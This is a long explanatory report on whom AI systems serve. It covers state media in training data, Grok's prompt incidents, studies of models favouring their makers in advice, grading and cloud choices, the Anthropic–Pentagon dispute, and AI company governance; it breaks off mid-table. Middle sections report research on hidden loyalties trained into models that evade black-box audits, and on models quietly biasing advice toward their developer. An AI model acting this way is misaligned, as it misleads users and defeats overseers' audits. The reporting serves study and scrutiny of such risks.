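American models also give answers more favourable to the Chinese government when people ask in Chinese. The most likely reason is their training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of training text for passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites copy the wording.

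To test whether state-scripted news changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave a small open-weight model extra training on it. After only 6,400 articles, its answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but a version trained on scripted news answered that it was not. Because the training data of commercial models are secret, the researchers compared those models' answers across languages. GPT-3.5's answers were substantially more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reports the same of GPT-4o and Claude Opus in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*.

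Governments other than China's also benefit. Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. The more a state controlled its media, the more favourably commercial models described its government in that language. This is only a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. But together with the training experiment, it is good evidence that state media affect models whose developers have never dealt with that state.

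OpenAI's and Anthropic's models slightly improve the Chinese Communist Party's image for readers of Chinese, though neither company has any evident wish to do so. This is evidence against the idea that a model simply favours its maker. The party published a great deal of free text, but it didn't build, direct or pay for the models. Waight and colleagues think that this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, but that governments now have a reason to seek it deliberately.

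### Grok and Elon Musk

Grok is the best-known case of a chatbot that echoes its owner, but it does so less consistently than its reputation suggests. It has at times named Musk among the leading spreaders of misinformation on X, the social network he owns. In February 2025, users found that Grok's hidden instructions included one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said an employee had added it without approval, and removed it. The instruction would have been largely unnecessary if training had already made Grok favour Musk.

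In May 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated questions by bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often posted about. xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's hidden instructions, and it promised to publish the instructions from then on. Waight and colleagues cite xAI's admission as an example of direct control by a developer. Such control takes little effort, since a few lines of text can change millions of conversations overnight. It can also be clumsy, and in this case users noticed within hours.

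In July 2025, when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts about it before answering. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but, because xAI had built it, had looked up what the company or Musk thought. xAI then changed the model's instructions to discourage this.

If that explanation is right, nobody told Grok to consult Musk, and it inferred that his view should count. The explanation came from the company with the most to gain from it, so it deserves some suspicion. But researchers have seen something similar in models from companies that Musk doesn't own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which models associated good words more strongly with their own maker and its chief executive than with rivals. When models were told that they were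 a fictional system called Kingo, they favoured Kingo's fictional maker, Ramp AI.

The company didn't exist, so no training text can have praised it. The preference must have come from the identity that the researchers gave the models, perhaps because people tend to write favourably about groups they belong to and models learn this habit. If so, a developer may get some favouritism just by telling a model who made it. But associating a company with pleasant words is very different from giving a customer bad advice, and only other experiments can show whether advice changes too.

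### Advice on jobs and investments

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a prompt in which a user says he is thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. The answer shouldn't depend much on which company he names. Claude models gave a lower probability when he named Anthropic, their maker, than when he named a rival. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly less favourable when he named Google.

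Claude's answers in another of the tests are harder to defend on the grounds that the question was partly about Anthropic, as the question about investing in Anthropic was. A user has an interesting job at one company and an offer of a duller but better-paid one at another. He asks only for relevant research papers, with two-sentence summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful by reshaping it, which is a reason to take the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. When the offer came from Anthropic, it also summarised the paper in a way that made moving sound more attractive.

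A user would struggle to notice this bias, because the paper is real and either summary might look fair by itself. It shows up only when someone runs the same question many times with different company names. Claude Fable 5 did mention a possible conflict of interest in about 58% of its reasoning summaries when Anthropic was making the offer, but in only 5% when Anthropic was the current employer. Most other models mentioned one less than 1% of the time.

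These results probably make Claude look worse than other models, because Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude. They also say that the biases are often small, that they tested no high-stakes decisions, and that they don't know where the bias comes from. Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers how Claude should relate to the company, so deliberate training might contribute, but nobody has shown that it does.

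Favouritism could also affect which AI products people buy, since companies increasingly use AI systems to grade the work of other AI systems. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, but the researchers randomly labelled them with the names of different models, so a fair grader would pick each name 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose the answer labelled with an old Claude model's name 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent showed no preference for its own company on the proofs, though it did on general questions.

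Another experiment, *Structured but Fragile* (2026), found no favouritism. Researchers swapped the names on plans for defending computer networks and had four models score them. Across 108 comparisons, putting the grader's own name on a plan changed its score by an average of zero, and the median change was also zero. Models may be fairer when they score a plan than when they must pick a winner. The average could also hide models that lean in opposite directions. For now, self-preference in grading looks real in some settings and absent in others. A company that wants fair grades can remove the names.

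### Software that buys from its maker

A developer gains most from its model's favouritism when the model's choice leads directly to a sale. Someone who asks a model to write a program often lets it choose which company's service will store the data or translate the text. Google and Amazon sell such services and also train models that write programs.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave 13 models 20 kinds of programming task for which several companies sell comparable services. They measured how often a model chose the service of its own maker or its maker's close partner. A model might choose Google's service just because it is popular, so the researchers subtracted how often three models with no ties to any of the sellers chose that same service. The difference is the extra business that the maker or partner gets.

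Six of the ten models with such ties showed a clear positive bias when they answered a single request. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest, at 18.8 percentage points. When models worked as agents and built a program of ten files, the bias mostly grew, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it reached 39.2 points. If the independent models chose Google for 30 programs out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose it for about 69. When its first file used a Google service, Google supplied an average of about 90% of the services in later files for unrelated jobs. A customer who later wanted to change supplier would have to rewrite much of the program.

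Catal and colleagues don't claim that anyone intended this bias, and they didn't test its cause. A company's own manuals may make up more of its training data than of its rivals'. Listing the alternatives in the request didn't reliably reduce the bias. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro were mixed, because it chose Google less often than the independent models did in single answers but 16.3 points more often as an agent. Intent matters less than revenue for the claim about builders, since Google earns the same from a sale whether or not its engineers planned the bias.

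The company that deploys a chatbot may want something different from the company that trained it, such as recommendations for sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A short extra request from the user removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve, but this defence did not apply to harmful products. Users can therefore avoid ordinary sponsored recommendations, but only if they know that the chatbot may favour sponsors and know what to ask. Users steered towards harmful products most need protection, and they can't rely on this defence.

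Sellers with no tie to either company can also profit. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) shows that models tend to recommend established brands, but that a rival can overcome this advantage by adding authoritative language, such as invented claims of clinical evidence, to its product description. By the paper's estimate, such language is worth about 0.17 rating points, and it costs nothing to write. A model that anyone can manipulate this way doesn't very reliably serve its maker's commercial interests or the user's.

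### Looking for a loyalty that someone has hidden

Anyone can find all these biases by asking enough questions. But a model can also be trained to hold an aim that it conceals. Such a hidden loyalty could serve a company, a government or a single employee, and in the worst case help a small group seize power. A customer worried about this would want an audit, so it matters whether audits can detect hidden loyalties.

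The results so far are discouraging. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes tests on models that researchers had trained to favour a particular principal under certain conditions. The auditor could talk to the model but couldn't inspect its inner workings. In the easiest version, the researchers told the auditor whom the model served and what sort of behaviour to look for. People read 20 transcripts for each model and found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 70% of them.

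That success rate is weak evidence that the auditor can detect a hidden loyalty, because the auditor's extreme prompts also drew loyal-looking answers from models without one. Among the smallest models, the ordinary version looked loyal in 70% of transcripts and the version with a hidden loyalty in only 40%. With samples of only 20, a measured rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Even so, an auditor who couldn't tell the two versions apart after learning the principal's name would be very unlikely to do so in a real case, where nobody supplies the name.

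The experiments on jobs and cloud services succeeded because researchers could guess what to vary. Anyone who suspects that Gemini favours Google can swap Google's name for Amazon's and compare the results. A hidden loyalty may stay inactive until a secret condition is met, so an outsider would have to guess both the condition and the beneficiary. Such loyalties might be easier to detect in larger models than in the small ones used in these tests, or they might be harder to detect.

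Auditors could avoid much of the guesswork if they could read the training data and the records of who changed the model and when. Developers usually keep both private.

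## Who prevails when developer, customer and state disagree?

A developer can influence what customers do with a model without giving it a hidden loyalty, by openly deciding what the model will refuse and making every customer accept its terms of use. In late 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to give up such terms. Anthropic kept two of them, and the lawsuits that followed produced an unusually detailed record of who can direct an AI system trained by one organisation and used by another.

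Most organisations rent or buy their models, so they share the final say over the system with a supplier. Even an organisation that trains its own model needs computers to run it on and a government that lets it do so.

### What each party can do

The developer has the most influence before anyone else uses the model. It chooses the training data, trains the model to help with some requests and refuse others, and writes the terms of use. Its control after that depends on where the model runs. If the model runs on the developer's computers and customers reach it over the internet, the developer can watch for misuse, replace the model or close an account the same day. If a customer runs a copy on its own machines, the developer can usually do none of this, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

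The customer chooses the tasks, writes the model's standing instructions, decides which data and tools the model can use, and can stop using it. A hospital that could switch to another model in a week can bargain with the developer over terms, but one that has built its records system around a single model mostly has to accept them.

The developer and the customer both depend on suppliers. Models often run in data centres owned by a separate cloud company, which can stop the work at once by suspending its service to either of them. A chip maker can refuse to sell more chips, but this mainly prevents growth, because it ordinarily can't switch off the ones it has delivered.

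A state can legislate, buy, ban or compel. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put national defence orders ahead of other work. A state can use the same powers on cloud companies and chip makers, so a government that doesn't know how to alter a model may still be able to stop it from running.

### How developers rank the people their models serve

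Developers can't supervise every conversation, so they train their models to rank the parties that give instructions. A written ranking of this kind is called a principal hierarchy. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 ranks Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), then users. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a manager, within limits that Anthropic sets. The order isn't strict, though. Users have some protections that operators can't remove, an operator who asks for something harmful loses some of Claude's trust, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests even from Anthropic.

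OpenAI's Model Spec, as of the end of 2025, gives each rule a level of authority. The highest are root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation. Below them come OpenAI's system rules, then the instructions of "developers" (OpenAI's term for its business customers), then those of users. At the bottom are guidelines, defaults that a model can drop when the context suggests it should.

Suppose a phone company builds a customer-service assistant and tells it to discuss current offers but not how to cancel a contract. A user asks how to cancel. Under either ranking, the model should decline to explain, because the company has a plausible business reason and outranks the user. The user shouldn't be able to change this by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. But Anthropic wants Claude to tell the user that it can't help with this, whatever the company says, so that the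 user can look elsewhere. Claude also shouldn't say that the contract can't be cancelled if it can. How candid OpenAI's model is depends on which level OpenAI has given the relevant rule on honesty.

Suppose a phone company tells its assistant to answer every question, and a user asks for help making a nerve agent. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models should both refuse, because neither developer lets a customer permit such help. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement, while OpenAI relies more on labelled ranks. Each developer wrote the ranking for its own model and put its own rules at the top.

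Neither ranking has a separate place for governments. A ministry that buys access to a model is a business customer, like the phone company, unless the developer agrees to something else. Anthropic's constitution covers only the Claude models offered for general use, so models that Anthropic makes for a government may follow different rules.

### Two uses that Anthropic wouldn't allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), they had been happy with it. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans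 and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could pick a target and fire by itself. With these terms in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which left them little room to make an exception.

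Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too valuable to do without.

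Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designations, under two statutes, are dated 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

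### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon's main argument is that a supplier shouldn't have a say in how the country fights. In a brief supporting the government, summarised in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

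This argument is better than the angry posts of 27 February might suggest, because a military has to know before the fighting starts whether its tools will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but officers in an emergency would then have needed an answer from a company's executives.

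The Pentagon's other examples are weaker. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, with stricter limits than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a military contractor about Claude's use in an operation overseas. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record identify this operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The record in California doesn't show whether the executive was concerned about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and before the designations Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Michael himself wrote that the contract clearly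 permitted this use.

Anthropic gave practical reasons for its limits. Amodei wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In his account, Anthropic set the limits because it knew how its models fail, not to second-guess the Pentagon about military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

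However, Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". That objection might remain even if a future Claude becomes reliable enough to resolve the argument about reliability. An officer who accepted all of Amodei's technical points could still wonder what Anthropic would object to next.

Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere, but disagreed about what else it could do to a supplier that refused its terms. Anthropic was selling one general-purpose product and trying to prohibit two of its uses. That limit is harder to define, and much harder to check, than the limit set by a company that won't make missiles, which doesn't sell any and has no further say over the trucks it does sell.

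### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because each statute has its own route of appeal. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. In Washington, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the other designation while they considered it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a military conflict. On 25 September they ruled against Anthropic, two to one.

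The statute before Lin defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that Congress had hidden attacks in mind, and that a company that argues openly about its contract isn't an adversary. She also found that the Pentagon hadn't properly considered milder measures. The Pentagon's regulations called for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but it came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract.

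Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's evidence showed that it could do neither, and the government stopped defending the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. But it also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, so the only remaining difference was that the Pentagon didn't trust Anthropic.

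Lin didn't believe this distrust was about sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing how the government might use Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She emphasised that the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

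In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges applied a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. RedState quotes him as accepting that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions", but this did not change the majority's conclusion.

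Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had stretched the law much too far. In her dissent, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she wrote that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and didn't mean the law to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

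Henderson's worry about the law's reach seems justified. Any company that decides what its product can do, such as a truck maker that fits a speed limiter, is "manipulating" it in the majority's sense. The act's other safeguards require the secretary to find in writing that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that milder measures aren't reasonably available. But they offer little protection if judges accept such findings too readily, and Lin found that under the other statute the Pentagon had merely asserted that milder measures were unavailable.

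The two rulings interpret different statutes, so both can stand on that point, but on free speech the judges drew different conclusions from the same events. Katsas held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without being punished for it, which supports his view. Answering a similar argument, Lin noted that the two restrictions had also existed for two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The refusal and the publicity came so close together that their timing can't show which of them prompted the decision. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, because in it he complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Speech therefore very probably played some part in the decision, even if the Pentagon would have dropped Claude anyway.

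### Did the appeal court rely on training or on updates?

In National Law Review's account of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the manipulation was the training that put restrictions into Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send out later updates. This matters for who controls a model, because a developer that can change a model in use has far more power than one that only trained it.

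Katsas's own words suggest that his reasoning rested on Claude's training. In his opening summary, he relies on the restrictions that Anthropic encodes into Claude, occasions when they stopped government users, and the dispute over the overseas operation, but doesn't mention updates. In another passage, quoted by MeriTalk, he wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". He therefore thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might fail when it was needed.

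Updates don't give Anthropic a separate power over Claude Gov. According to undisputed evidence before the California court, a deployed Claude model stays as it is, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon decides whether to deploy it. So even if the majority was also worried about updates, its concern was Anthropic's power to shape a model before delivering it.

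The courts appear to contradict each other on whether Anthropic can enforce its two limits. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, while Katsas wrote that it could enforce them through training. They can both be right, because Anthropic can't enforce the limits on a model it has already delivered, but it could train the next one to refuse the forbidden tasks.

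The Pentagon's testing should reveal a crude attempt to do this. It is less certain to reveal a subtle one, since auditors have struggled to find loyalties that researchers hid in models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas was concerned that the model was unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Their concern about AI is reasonable, but it applies just as much to the suppliers that the Pentagon kept.

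Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports the government's argument that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation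 that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force, as does Lin's injunction against the other designation.

### What China requires of its providers

Chinese law sets many of a model's refusals before a public service opens, so officials don't have to bargain over them in the same way. The interim measures on generative AI that took effect in 2023 make a provider responsible for its service's output as though it had produced the content itself. These rules probably also explain why Chinese models avoid so many political questions. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and distributing it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report the content to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn the user or restrict or end their access, keep records and report that too.

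Chinese regulators can inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. The Pentagon had much less information when it speculated about hidden biases in Claude. A separate law from 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, though lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends.

These powers have limits. The 2023 measures apply only to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese manufacturer that runs a model only for its own engineers has more freedom under them than a company with a public chatbot. When a Chinese developer publishes an open-weight model, a user abroad can download it and train away the refusals. The developer can't prevent this, and the Chinese state would struggle to.

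The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, while Chinese regulators demand more refusals from their developers' models, but both governments wanted the final say over what a model may refuse. No American law specified what Claude must be willing to do for the military, so the government had to use its powers as a buyer and stretch a procurement statute. It also had to defend itself in court, where one judge stopped much of what it was doing within a month. By contrast, a Chinese provider whose service fails its security assessment has no existing business to protect while it disputes the result.

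### Who could stop whom

Anthropic couldn't have stopped a military operation, because once it had delivered Claude Gov, it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block them, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If the Pentagon had secretly used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out. If it had found out, its remedies would have been to complain, sue or withhold the next model.

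The Pentagon could stop using Claude at any time, and it could keep Claude out of its contractors' defence work. But it had no authority to cut Anthropic off from all business with military contractors, as Hegseth had ordered in his post, and the government conceded this in court. The post still hurt Anthropic's business. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with fears and doubts, and one partner that had been paying it millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026.

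Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so it is still unknown whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. An order to deliver an existing model would be fairly easy to obey. An order to train a new model without certain refusals would require skilled people to do work they object to, and the government might find it hard to tell whether they had done it well.

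Each party therefore controlled something different. Anthropic controlled what went into the model, and the Pentagon controlled what it was used for after delivery. As a buyer, the American state could only stop doing business with Anthropic, but as a sovereign it could also make other companies do so, at least in defence work. Chinese regulators decide whether a service may be offered to the public, so they can influence how its model is trained without training it themselves.

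The dispute only partly supports the claim that an AI system serves the organisation that builds it. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon, the customer it wanted to apply them to. To keep its freedom of action, the Pentagon gave up a model whose abilities its own secretary had praised. An organisation that trains its own model and runs it on its own computers best meets the condition of direction, although it still needs the state's permission. For everyone else, the degree of direction depends on their contract, technical access and alternatives.

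Hegseth could refuse to compromise because he had other suppliers. If one developer had a system that no rival could match, the state would lose far more by walking away, and it would be more tempted to use the Defense Production Act or nationalise the developer outright. The developer's lead would therefore strengthen both its ability to refuse the state's demands and the state's reason to override that refusal.

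## Who inside a company or state would the system serve?

An organisation that wins every dispute with its suppliers, customers and government still has to decide what its AI system should do. Its shareholders may want profit, its directors may want to protect a public mission, and its executives and staff have their own careers to consider. A state's president, generals and voters disagree at least as often. The condition of unity holds only if the people in charge use the system for the whole organisation.

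No company or state has ever met this condition completely. Leaders need other people to run anything, which is one thing that stops them from serving only themselves, and a capable AI workforce could remove that need.

### The iron law of oligarchy

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels asked why Europe's socialist parties, which existed to give workers power, gave so little of it to their own members. He looked mostly at Germany's Social Democrats. A party as large as theirs can't settle everything in meetings of its members, so it hires full-time officials. These officials learn to negotiate, edit the party's newspapers and manage its money, and after a few years the ordinary members can't easily replace them. Most members are also busy and happy to leave the work to them. Because the officials owe their income and status to the party, they avoid anything that might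 endanger it, including the revolution it had promised. Michels called this pattern the iron law of oligarchy, or rule by a few.

Michels's "iron law of oligarchy" is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on leaders being wicked, but "iron" was too strong a word for a tendency. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two organised parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. Unhappy shareholders can also check a company's managers by selling their shares or backing a bidder who promises new management. The tendency is strongest where leaders control the information and nobody has organised an opposition.

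AI could leave a company's directors better or less well informed. If the executives' system drafts everything the directors read, the directors will know even less than they do now. A board with its own system, though, could have it read every document the managers produce.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

In November 2023 a nonprofit board legally controlled OpenAI. On 17 November the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it thought he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the staff revolted, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he had his job back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

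The outcome fits Michels up to a point. The directors had the legal power, but nearly all the employees were loyal to Altman and threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have left the board with few staff. However, these employees weren't the passive members that Michels described, since they got their way within a week. An independent review later found that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not out of concern about AI safety, so the crisis wasn't clearly a contest between safety and profit.

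The same dispute would go differently at a company whose AI agents did most of the research. Employees who threatened to leave would have much less leverage, because the work would continue without them. This wouldn't necessarily help the chief executive. A board that could lock him out of the computers could fire him and keep the agents running. But if the agents took orders only from him, a vote to fire him would have no effect. The outcome would depend on who held the passwords, not only on the company's charter.

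In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the business, which also affects how the gains are shared. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special Class N share preserves this control even if the foundation sells its whole stake. The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

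These are real powers, but the board that failed in 2023 also had the legal power it needed. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so to a large extent they oversee themselves. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the new terms are better than earlier proposals but that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some effort to keep the roles separate. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings without a vote. Ordinarily, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

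Outsiders have had mixed success in holding OpenAI to its mission. California's attorney general got the foundation's powers written into a memorandum before letting the restructuring go ahead. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its nonprofit purpose, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI* reports that the judge dismissed those claims. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission because, as Mondaq's Chinese-language *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains, the verdict form told jurors to stop once they had found the claims late.

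### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its safeguard before any such crisis. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The trust kept this power when Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. In most other shareholder votes, including the election of the remaining three directors, the seven founders have 50.1% of the votes through a company they own together, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder gets one vote on how to cast the founders' block.

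The trust can't directly fire Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Its power works through the board, so it would have to appoint directors willing to remove him (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Even a vacancy can weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the share sale, when the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela and a representative of the investors. The chief executive could break a tie, so Amodei would have won if the board had split along those lines.

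Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the trust is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve on it. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could protect the mission or make the trustees less independent. Frazier also found no explicit rule about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Michels would probably have asked who keeps the trustees informed, since they serve one-year terms and must depend on the executives for much of what they know about the company's models.

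Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more freedom to refuse money. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* illustrates this with Musk's takeover of Twitter. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him with the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered what he might do with the company.

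The same freedom makes directors harder to hold to account. It is much harder to show that a company has failed to benefit humanity than that it has missed its profit target, especially when the company chooses how to measure the benefit. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's trust gives somebody other than the founders a way to act on such a failure, which few listed companies can offer. That power will matter only if the trustees notice the failure in time and the staff accept their decision.

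### How many supporters does a ruler need?

Selectorate theory starts with the people whose support a leader needs to stay in charge, rather than those a charter says may remove the leader. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call these people the winning coalition, which is part of the selectorate, the larger group of everyone with some part in choosing the leader. A leader can reward the coalition with private benefits, such as cash, contracts and jobs, or with public goods that everyone enjoys, such as clean water and honest courts.

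A hypothetical example shows why the size of the coalition matters. A country has two million people, and its government has $1 billion to spend. The ruler can share the money among supporters or spend it on clinics, schools and clean water. These services are worth $2,000 to each resident, or $4 billion in all.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Cash for each supporter | Value of services to each supporter | Supporters prefer |
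|---|---|---|---|
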